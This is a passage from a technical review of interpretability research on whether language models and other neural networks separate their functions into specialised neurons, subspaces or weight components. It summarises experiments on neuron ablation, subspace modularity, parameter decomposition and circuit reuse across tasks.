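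Han and colleagues then tested whether one task's neurons mattered for other tasks. To test the neurons for addition on a logic puzzle, for example, they would run the model on the puzzle but give those neurons the activations they would have had on the altered version of the puzzle. If the puzzle depends on those neurons, this pushes the model towards the wrong answer. They tested all 2,070 combinations of one task's neurons with a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

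The results for each domain were as follows. The accuracy columns show percentage points lost.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons ablated: loss on other tasks in the domain | Own neurons ablated: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: loss in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
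| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the headline averages because it has 20 of the 46 tasks, and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If the four domains counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

Language separates most clearly. The neurons for language and those for reasoning each hardly matter for the other function, which is a double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling its neurons lowered scores on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, and the difference between effects inside and outside the domain was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

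The researchers also checked whether the four domains would emerge without their labels. They gave a clustering algorithm only the overlaps between tasks and had it form four groups. The groups matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is what chance would produce. This is good evidence that the domain boundaries correspond to something in the models. It does not show that four is the natural number of groups, because the researchers fixed that number in advance.

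Neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, with language neurons also present in the early layers. Cutting a model into blocks of layers would therefore not isolate any one domain.

### Checks on the result

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary as well as reasoning. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so the neurons might reflect only what the prompts are about. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same clustering on four measures of how similar the prompts are. The adjusted Rand index was 0.12 for word frequencies, 0.36 for a standard set of word vectors, 0.39 for a model that encodes the meaning of whole sentences, and 0.04 for the token vectors of one of the six models, all well below 0.78.

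They also estimated how much being in the same domain raised the overlap between two tasks after controlling for similarity. The effect remained significant with every measure of similarity, but it was only 0.14 with the sentence-encoding model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. The meaning of the prompts may therefore explain part of the pattern. Their format may also explain some of it, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples.

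Another check used GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. It answered both versions correctly in 77% of language pairs and in 3% to 9% of reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores are below chance because the model tended to give the same answer to both versions. If the grouping came from the texts or from attribution patching, it should also appear in this model, but it mostly did not. The gap between within-domain and cross-domain overlap was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in each of the larger models, and fell to 0.17 without the language tasks.

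This makes it unlikely that the texts alone produce the pattern, but GPT-2 Small differs from the other models in size as well as ability. It has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is only 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better comparison, because it would have the same number of neurons but less ability.

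The size of the effects depends on the ablation method. Han and colleagues compared three methods in Qwen2.5-32B. Counterfactual ablation of formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, whereas mean ablation lowered them by 8.0 and zero ablation by 6.2. For physical reasoning the figures were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7. Losses were larger within the domain than outside it with every method, so the neurons are specific in all three tests. But counterfactual activations carry information that favours the wrong answer, and much of the loss under counterfactual ablation comes from misleading the model. Mean and zero ablation only remove the neurons' information, and the model kept most of its ability under both, so most of these functions can work without their top neurons.

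The results also depend on the 0.1% threshold. The next table gives results for other thresholds. The overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains counted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
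| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains is statistically significant at every threshold, but it shrinks as the sets grow. Han and colleagues conclude that the most important neurons for a task are the most specific to its domain, and that larger sets add weaker neurons that many tasks share. Some convergence is inevitable, because large enough sets drawn from the same network must overlap. Still, the top 5% of neurons have a much larger effect on a task than the top 0.1%, so the less specific neurons also contribute to performance. This is one reason the result is compatible with studies that find no specificity.

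Because it uses minimal pairs, the method, like other forms of patching, also misses neurons that matter equally to both versions, such as those that parse the English sentences. It scores only the last token, so it leaves out work that neurons do at earlier positions, such as registering that Ali lost. The method therefore finds neurons that help to decide between two answers at the end of the prompt, and two domains could share a great deal of earlier processing and still appear separate.

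The comparison with the brain is less certain than the separation itself. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested many of these tasks with brain imaging. They assigned those tasks to domains based on what each brain network generally does, and they call these assignments well-motivated hypotheses. If imaging showed, for example, that judging whether an action is moral engages a different network from inferring someone's beliefs, the models' neurons would still group as they do, but they would match the brain less well.

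### Interference and energy

One explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and it uses less if each task activates only a small group of neurons. Han and colleagues point out that this cannot explain specialisation in a transformer, because its training objective does not penalise the number of active neurons. If their result holds, functions can separate without pressure to save energy, although that pressure may still have contributed in the brain.

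On this view, functions may use separate neurons because sharing neurons could cause interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to rule out suspects, work out a motive and determine whether a bullet could have come through the window. If these computations used the same neurons, their signals could interfere with one another. During training, an adjustment that improves arithmetic could also damage social reasoning if both depend on the same neurons.

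Han and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying the amount of interference. Avoiding interference is a good reason for a network to keep computations apart, but not necessarily to use separate neurons for them. Two signals along directions at right angles do not interfere either, even if every neuron takes part in both. The tanh networks learned the same tasks as the softplus networks and presumably had to avoid the same interference, yet far fewer of their neurons specialised.

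Han and colleagues also argue that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems because it appears in both brains and language models. They compare this with wings, which evolved separately in bats and birds. But language models learned from text written by people, which weakens the comparison. That text may already contain some of the divisions in human thought, in which case the models did not arrive at them independently.

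### Language units without reasoning units

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) had already looked for specialised units in language models, in *The LLM Language Network*, and succeeded mainly with language. They borrowed the localizer procedure from neuroscience, in which researchers present two kinds of stimulus, only one of which strongly engages the function of interest, and look for the brain areas that respond more to that kind. They applied the same procedure to a model's units. Ablating the units they found for language significantly impaired performance on language tasks, but according to Han and colleagues, the results for reasoning were mixed.

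Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, studied reasoning in 16 models. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they compared stories about a person who holds a false belief with stories about an out-of-date photograph. In both, a representation no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from ablating random units and the least active units.

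Ablating the top units did not lower performance significantly more than the controls did on any benchmark. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the mathematics units did more harm than ablating the theory-of-mind units, so there was no sign of a double dissociation.

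Four of the six models in Han and colleagues' study were also among these 16, so the disagreement probably comes from the methods. A localizer selects units that respond to a contrast, whether or not the output depends on them. Attribution patching also uses the gradient, so it favours units that influence the answer. Jamaa and colleagues ablated coordinates of each transformer block's output, while Han and colleagues worked with neurons inside the MLP blocks. Jamaa and colleagues also suggest that their small set of stimuli, with only ten stories of each kind for theory of mind, may have been too narrow. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against localizers than against specialised neurons, but it also shows that a plausible choice of units can easily fail a causal test.

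### Neurons with a single meaning

Superposition makes neurons share features, so the view that separate functions use separate neurons would be more convincing if most neurons had one clear role. Several studies from late 2026 report that they do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both positive and negative activations has two poles. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

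Cammarata disputes that superposition is the main reason neurons look polysemantic, and argues that a neuron usually acquires extra meanings by extending one it already has. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. The three would look unrelated to someone who saw only the final list. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret, but when the model was retrained with later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

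The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one includes, as Cammarata says in the essay. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports a more qualified result. Most neurons in another Qwen model have either one role or one that accounts for nearly all their causal effect, but some are genuinely polysemantic. The paper also tested its descriptions of neurons. A judge model given only a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a given passage.

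Researchers at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Only the amount and sign can change, so a neuron that responds to very different texts may contribute the same thing each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

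These findings make neurons a more reasonable unit for studying circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as features. Researchers may therefore be able to find compact circuits without replacing neurons with other units.

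A neuron can have one meaning without belonging to a module, because its meaning depends on what activates it and what it contributes, while modularity depends on which abilities fail without it. The "John" neuron has a clear role, but it serves both religious knowledge and knowledge of software, so ablating it could affect both. If every neuron were like this, a researcher could label them all and still find no set of neurons specific to either subject. A neuron that responds to both remainders and square roots has two meanings, but it could still belong to a mathematics module if it matters only for mathematics.

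A function also usually needs many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they generally had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A single prediction involves far more neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the count grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Han and colleagues' sets are much smaller, with at most 2,523 neurons, so they can be specific to a domain even if most of the neurons that a model needs for the same prediction serve every domain.

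## The view that functions separate into directions or weight components

A network with few specialised neurons can still keep its functions separate, because functions can occupy separate directions in activation space that don't line up with the neurons. Every neuron then takes part in several functions, but a researcher can disable one function and spare the others by removing the right direction.

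### A two-neuron example

Suppose a network works out the size and the distance of an object, and call the two results a and b. If neuron 1 carries a and neuron 2 carries b, ablating either neuron removes one result and leaves the other intact. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The activations become

neuron 1 = 0.71(a − b) and neuron 2 = 0.71(a + b),

and the next layer can still recover both results:

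a = 0.71(neuron 2 + neuron 1) and b = 0.71(neuron 2 − neuron 1).

If a is 2 and b is 1, the activations are 0.71 and 2.12. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes both results to 1.5, and setting neuron 2 to zero changes them to 0.5 and −0.5. Removing either neuron breaks both functions, so a test on neurons would suggest that the functions are inseparable.

Ablating the direction for a, by contrast, removes the object's size but leaves the distance correct. The direction is (0.71, 0.71), and a's contribution to the activations is (1.41, 1.41). Subtracting that contribution leaves (−0.71, 0.71), from which the next layer computes a = 0 and b = 1.

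Here there are as many dimensions as functions, so deleting one function's direction doesn't affect the others. In the superposition example, three features had to share two dimensions, so deleting one direction weakened the other features. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Saha, Bergen and Khosla, therefore treats as separate questions whether a representation is spread over many neurons and whether it contains independent subspaces. A rotation can spread two functions over every neuron and keep them independent, but a representation can also be spread over many neurons without containing any independent subspaces.

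A network's activation function may influence whether it learns a rotated arrangement. If a is 1 and b is 2, neuron 1's activation is −0.71. A ReLU would turn that into zero, and both results would be 1.5. The unrotated arrangement doesn't have this problem as long as a and b are positive. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that networks seem to have some tendency to align with their neurons because activation functions act on each neuron separately. Tanh lets negative values through, which could be one reason neurons specialise less in tanh networks than in softplus networks.

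### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turn this idea into a test by multiplying a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and dividing the result into three blocks. The first block should serve function A and the second function B. The third, called the residual, holds everything else. The researchers define three levels of modularity by how freely Q can transform the activations.

At the unit level, which corresponds to the neuron view, Q is a permutation and only reorders the neurons. At the orthogonal level, Q can also rotate the space, as in the example above, but it must preserve lengths and angles. At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. Every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible, so the levels are nested. The strictest level at which two functions separate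 indicates how the network arranges them.

The linear level matters when the directions for two functions are not at right angles. Suppose the direction for a lies along neuron 1 and the direction for b lies halfway between the two neurons, so that neuron 1 is a + 0.71b and neuron 2 is 0.71b. No rotation can put a and b on separate axes, because rotation keeps the angle between their directions at 45 degrees. An invertible linear map can separate them, since neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives a, and 1.41 times neuron 2 gives b.

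In their experiments with recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts. One had to produce the answers to task A from the first block alone, and the other the answers to task B from the second block alone. This makes each block sufficient for its task, but a block may still hold information about the other task, and the network might not depend on that block. They therefore tested the blocks by ablation. At every time step, they applied Q to the activations, set one block to zero, converted the result back and let the network continue.

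They summarise the results in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max[ min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 ].

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own subspace is ablated. C₁ and C₂ are the drops on each task when the other task's subspace is ablated. The index uses the smaller S and the larger C, so one strong dissociation cannot make up for a weak one.

One experiment used ten tanh networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a cue for which one to report. The intact networks were right on about 87.2% of trials of each kind. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8% for motion and 83.6% for colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 55.8% for colour and 84.6% for motion. From these averages,

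DDI = min(0.364, 0.314) − max(0.026, 0.036) = 0.28.

The index can in theory reach 1, but random guesses on this task are right half the time, so completely losing an ability would lower accuracy by only about 37 points. A score of 0.28 is therefore a strong dissociation. Only the linear level produced it, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero at every subspace size the researchers tried.

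Ablation was necessary because a direction can carry information that the network doesn't rely on to answer. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. It accounted for 77% of the variance, but ablating it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

The other main experiment used the 11-task networks whose neurons differed so much in specialisation. For the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks, the softplus networks were modular at every level, with an index of 0.59 for neurons chosen by fractional task variance, 0.73 for rotations and 0.70 for invertible maps. In the tanh networks, neurons chosen the same way scored 0.00, and training a permutation to find better neurons raised this only to 0.08. Rotations reached 0.37 and invertible maps 0.47.

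These networks had therefore separated the two tasks considerably, although no selection of neurons revealed this. They were still less modular than the softplus networks. An answer counts as correct if it lies within 36 degrees of the target, so a guess succeeds a fifth of the time, and losing a task entirely would typically lower accuracy by 75 to 80 percentage points. The drop comes close to that limit in the softplus networks but not in the tanh networks.

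### Whether the map creates the separation

A flexible enough map might produce a separation that the network doesn't have. An invertible map for 256 neurons has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, and Saha and colleagues trained theirs to fit the two tasks. During training on the 11-task networks, they also saved the version of the map whose ablations did the most damage to the intended tasks. They measured the final index on new trials, which guards against a map that only fits the trials it was trained on, but the map might still have produced the separation.

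For the motion and colour networks, the researchers compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. This rules out stretching alone as the cause, but the test is easy to pass because a random subspace is unlikely to match any particular function. As a second control, the researchers trained new maps on shuffled answers, and these had an average index of only 0.010.

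The most informative control uses real tasks that share a computation. In one pair, both tasks require choosing the stronger of two stimuli, but only one has a delay between them. In another, one task adds a cue about which stimuli to ignore. Saha and colleagues trained maps on these pairs by the same procedure and took the best result across all settings. The index was at most 0.052 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the tanh networks. The maps could separate unrelated tasks but not these overlapping ones, so the successful separations probably reflect something in the networks and not just the flexibility of the maps.

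These controls do not show that a network consists entirely of modules, because the researchers chose the two functions in advance and the residual block can contain parts that both functions depend on. In the motion and colour networks, ablating the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by around 15 points, to about 72%. The two functions therefore depended on shared subspaces as well as separate ones.

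### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to pretrained vision and language models, but with a different training objective. For images, they made artificial versions of photographs in the styles of different paintings. One block had to give similar values to the same scene in two styles, and the other to different scenes in the same style. For each block, the loss on an image is

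−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ],

where s⁺ is its similarity to the matching image, the sum runs over images that do not match, and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. For language models, they paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words.

Retrieval tests compared the blocks. The image test set combined 100 scenes with 100 styles, so every image had 99 others with the same style and 99 with the same content. The style ratio compares how many of an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block share its style with how many do in the content block. The content ratio does the same for content. A ratio of 1 means the two counts are equal. For language, the score is the correct block's proportional advantage in finding a matching sentence. A syntax score of 0.95 means the meaning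 block found only 5% as many grammatical matches as the syntax block.

| Map | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Syntax score, GPT-2 XL | Meaning score, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Selecting neurons barely separated the two properties in Swin-Base, a vision transformer, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, while invertible maps separated them well. The methods ranked in the same order for most of the other vision models, but the convolutional ResNets were an exception. For ResNet-50, even an invertible map gave ratios of only 1.2. The meaning scores may partly reflect vocabulary, because paraphrases often share words.

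Random content and style labels brought the ratios for Swin-Base back to about 1. In another control, the researchers tried to separate the exact content of handwritten digit images from the digit's category. The method failed, as it should have, since anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the category.

All of this evidence concerns what information the blocks contain. The paper's abstract describes content and style, and syntax and meaning, as dissociating under ablation, but in the vision and language experiments Saha and colleagues measured retrieval and did not ablate a block to observe the model's behaviour. They suggest this test as the natural next step, for example by removing the content subspace and checking whether object recognition fails while judgements of texture survive. The test matters because, in their own motion experiment, the direction that best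 predicted motion had almost no effect on the answers. The retrieval results therefore show that the information is separable, but not whether the computations that use it are also separable.

### Sparse autoencoders

This method also requires a researcher to name two functions and supply examples of each. A sparse autoencoder looks for useful directions without being given any functions. It is a small network that encodes a layer's activations x as a long list of non-negative feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations as

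x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a learned direction and b is a constant. In a common version, training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second favours explanations that use few features at once. There can be many more features than neurons, so the method allows for superposition.

Each feature may be a part with a single role, but the choice of features is not unique. A larger autoencoder may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas in lists and commas in legal documents, even though the model has not changed. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) also points to large reconstruction errors and to the fact that the features do not explain why some of their directions lie close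 together. Above all, a sparse autoencoder describes the results of a network's computations but not how the weights produce them.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights directly. Braun and colleagues argue that the weights are the natural place to look for the mechanisms that training produces, because training adjusts the weights. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and express it as a sum of weight components, which they call parameter components. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, so it can span several neurons, attention heads or layers, though most of its values can be zero.

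The two-neuron example shows how this works. The next layer recovered a and b with a matrix whose rows are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Writing a semicolon between rows,

[0.71 0.71; −0.71 0.71] = [0.71 0.71; 0 0] + [0 0; −0.71 0.71].

The first piece computes only a and the second only b, although both take input from both neurons. Deleting the first piece removes a and leaves b unchanged. The original matrix has rank two, while each piece has rank one, meaning it responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output.

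Countless other pairs of matrices add up to the same total, so researchers need criteria for choosing among them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the pieces to have four properties:

- Parameter faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few pieces as possible for any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: every set of pieces that includes the needed ones reproduces the network's output.
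- Simplicity: each piece involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Without simplicity, a single piece containing the entire network would meet the other three conditions.

The method reached this form in three stages, starting with Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition. This version used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. It then ran the network with only the few components that contributed most and adjusted them to reproduce that output. A penalty on rank kept the components simple. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. But every component took up as much memory as the whole network, gradient-based estimates of importance can be wrong, and the results depended heavily on how many components the researchers allowed for each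 input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents, each confined to a single weight matrix. Subcomponents that belong to one larger mechanism can be grouped afterwards. They also replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. A small additional network assigns every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

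m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. One with an importance of 0 can take any strength from fully off to fully on, and one with an importance of 0.2 can take any strength from 0.2 to 1.

Training minimises the difference between the masked network's outputs and the original's, plus a penalty on the importance values. The penalty pushes every g towards zero, while the output difference pushes g up for any subcomponent the network needs. Because the masks are random, the network has to work with many combinations of unneeded subcomponents, not only with all of them removed. For example, if one subcomponent adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the output, so the method should mark both as important.

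This version recovered the mechanisms in harder toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) applied the approach to small transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* then extended it to an entire language model with two main changes. It added adversarial masks to the random ones, using an optimiser to find masks that do as much damage as possible within the permitted range. It also penalised subcomponents that are needed on many inputs, because one rank-one matrix can otherwise combine unrelated mechanisms.

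### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents available, and each token position needed an average of 205, or about 2% of those in use. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. For transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate the computation of MLP blocks, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. Parameter decomposition therefore seems to avoid feature splitting.

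Many subcomponents had recognisable roles but were spread across more than one attention head. For example, several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and one pair of subcomponents spanning those heads accounts for much of this behaviour. Ablating one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while almost no other subcomponent of the same matrix had a noticeable effect. Ablating a whole head would have removed only part of this function, along with unrelated functions.

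The researchers also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning left six subcomponents in two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other predicting a pronoun after "lost". With only these six, the probability rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the pruned subcomponents were adversarially masked. The six were therefore enough to produce the answer but didn't fully explain how the model reaches it. When the researchers included adversarial masks in the pruning itself, 150 subcomponents remained, and the probability under adversarial masking was 0.443. Of these 150, 95 also appeared at the same positions in the corresponding circuit for "The prince lost his".

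Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether a single subcomponent could be changed in isolation. They took one that was active on emoticons and rewrote its output direction so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked with limited effects on other text, but a conventional adjustment trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects. The researchers had also deliberately picked a behaviour with a few dedicated subcomponents.

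The decomposition is still an approximation. With only the subcomponents marked as needed, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can also severely disrupt the output. The change in output, measured by KL divergence (zero when two sets of predictions are identical), was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks but 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think perfect robustness is desirable, because an adversary can exploit tiny interference from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

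The method also does not find exactly the same pieces every time. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report that the best-matching subcomponents from two full decompositions of this model had average cosine similarities of 0.48 for their output directions and 0.51 for their input directions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism of rank two can be split into two rank-one pieces in many ways, and only their sum has a definite meaning. But because of this variation, researchers cannot assume that each subcomponent is a distinct module.

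Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether ordinary networks have a true decomposition, or whether researchers just prefer the shortest and simplest explanation.

### Targeting one function

Even if a network uses only 2% of its pieces on each token, its functions may not be separate, because the same pieces may serve many tasks. Vigouroux and Sharkey come closer to testing specificity. Their method decomposes only the mechanisms active on chosen inputs and leaves the other weights in one large remainder. It also trains on ordinary text so that the pieces it finds interfere as little as possible with other inputs.

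In the same four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these predicted CSS much as the original did, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but on English and other programming languages the divergence was 2 or more. By themselves, then, the subcomponents support CSS and little else. They are not all specific to CSS, however, because many were also active on other text, and removing all 1,638 would have damaged other abilities. The researchers had to search for a smaller group that was rarely active elsewhere, and ablating that group harmed CSS while sparing other languages.

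The clearest separation was between two very narrow functions in a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually abbreviate the libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd", and the model had memorised both abbreviations. Among 248 subcomponents, some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one library erased its abbreviation with almost no effect on other text. Swapping the output directions of two matched pairs made the model abbreviate numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". This is a double dissociation between weight components, but it separates two memorised phrases rather than broad abilities such as language and reasoning.

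### The redundancy problem

Minimality can cause the method to leave out real mechanisms. Suppose a network has two mechanisms, A and B, either of which can produce the right answer alone. If the method gives A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0, every permitted mask keeps A fully on. The output then stays correct whatever happens to B, so even an adversary cannot reveal the omission. Marking B as important too would only increase the penalty, so the decomposition tends to report one mechanism and omit the other.

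This would make a function look more compact than it is. A developer who deleted A to remove a dangerous ability might find that B still provided the ability. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, this risk applies to all current forms of parameter decomposition, but it may be worse in their targeted version because the hidden mechanism is left in the undivided remainder.

Researchers looked for hidden backups by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once in a reduced model containing only the active subcomponents. If a backup exists outside the reduced model, the ablation should do little damage in the full model and more in the reduced one. To check the test, they built a toy network with two attention layers and randomly switched off one layer or the other during training, which forced the network to learn the same copying task in both. The decomposition missed many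 of the redundant attention mechanisms, and the test detected this.

In the language models, the test found no sign that the decomposition had missed backups for the numpy and pandas phrases. For CSS, it gave preliminary evidence that the decomposition had missed some redundant mechanisms. The test works only when the backup compensates almost completely in the full model and the damage in the reduced model is large enough to measure. Only a small fraction of subcomponents met both conditions, so the decomposition may have missed other backups that the test did not detect.

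## The view that functions share most of their parts

Many of the subcomponents that a small language model needed for CSS were also active on other text. Researchers who think that functions share most of their parts consider this normal. In their view, a network learns general operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, and combines them differently for each task. Few of the parts that one task needs would then be used only for that task, so removing them would also harm performance on many other tasks.

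This view is compatible with some modularity. If one group of attention heads copied words in every task, it would be a module for copying, though not for any particular task. How modular a network is therefore depends largely on whether its shared parts carry out an identifiable operation or only provide something that every computation needs.

### One algorithm for two tasks

Indirect object identification is the task of completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether GPT-2 Medium reuses its circuit for this task in another task with different grammar and subject matter. In the second task, the model reads a list of objects, such as a green cup, a red pen and a blue bowl, and has to give the colour of one of them.

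Researchers traced direct effects with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a change to one part reaches only chosen later parts. In the name task, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Inhibition heads pass this on to mover heads, which attend less to the repeated name and copy the other one. In the colour task, many of the same heads detect that "pen" has occurred twice, but a different set of heads then steers the mover heads towards the right colour. Of the 32 heads among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both.

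GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since the researchers used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend. But changing only the inhibition heads still raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap, because the circuit from one task correctly predicted the effect of a change in another.

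Other pairs of tasks overlapped much less. When the model had to name a year later than a given one, only three or four of the 18 components in its circuit also belonged to the name or colour circuits. The circuit for capital cities shared four of its 16 components, all of them mover heads. The overlap between the name and colour tasks also shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's output, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the top heads for each task in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads, so a larger network may perform the same operation in several places, which a count of shared parts would miss.

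Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied tasks with more in common: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. They pruned GPT-2 Small to the components each task needed and found four attention heads that mattered for all three. Removing any one of them lowered performance by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task. One of these heads detects items that follow each other in order, another passes this information to the end of the prompt, and a third attends to the latest item. A late MLP block is then mainly responsible for producing the next item. Llama-2-7B has heads with similar roles.

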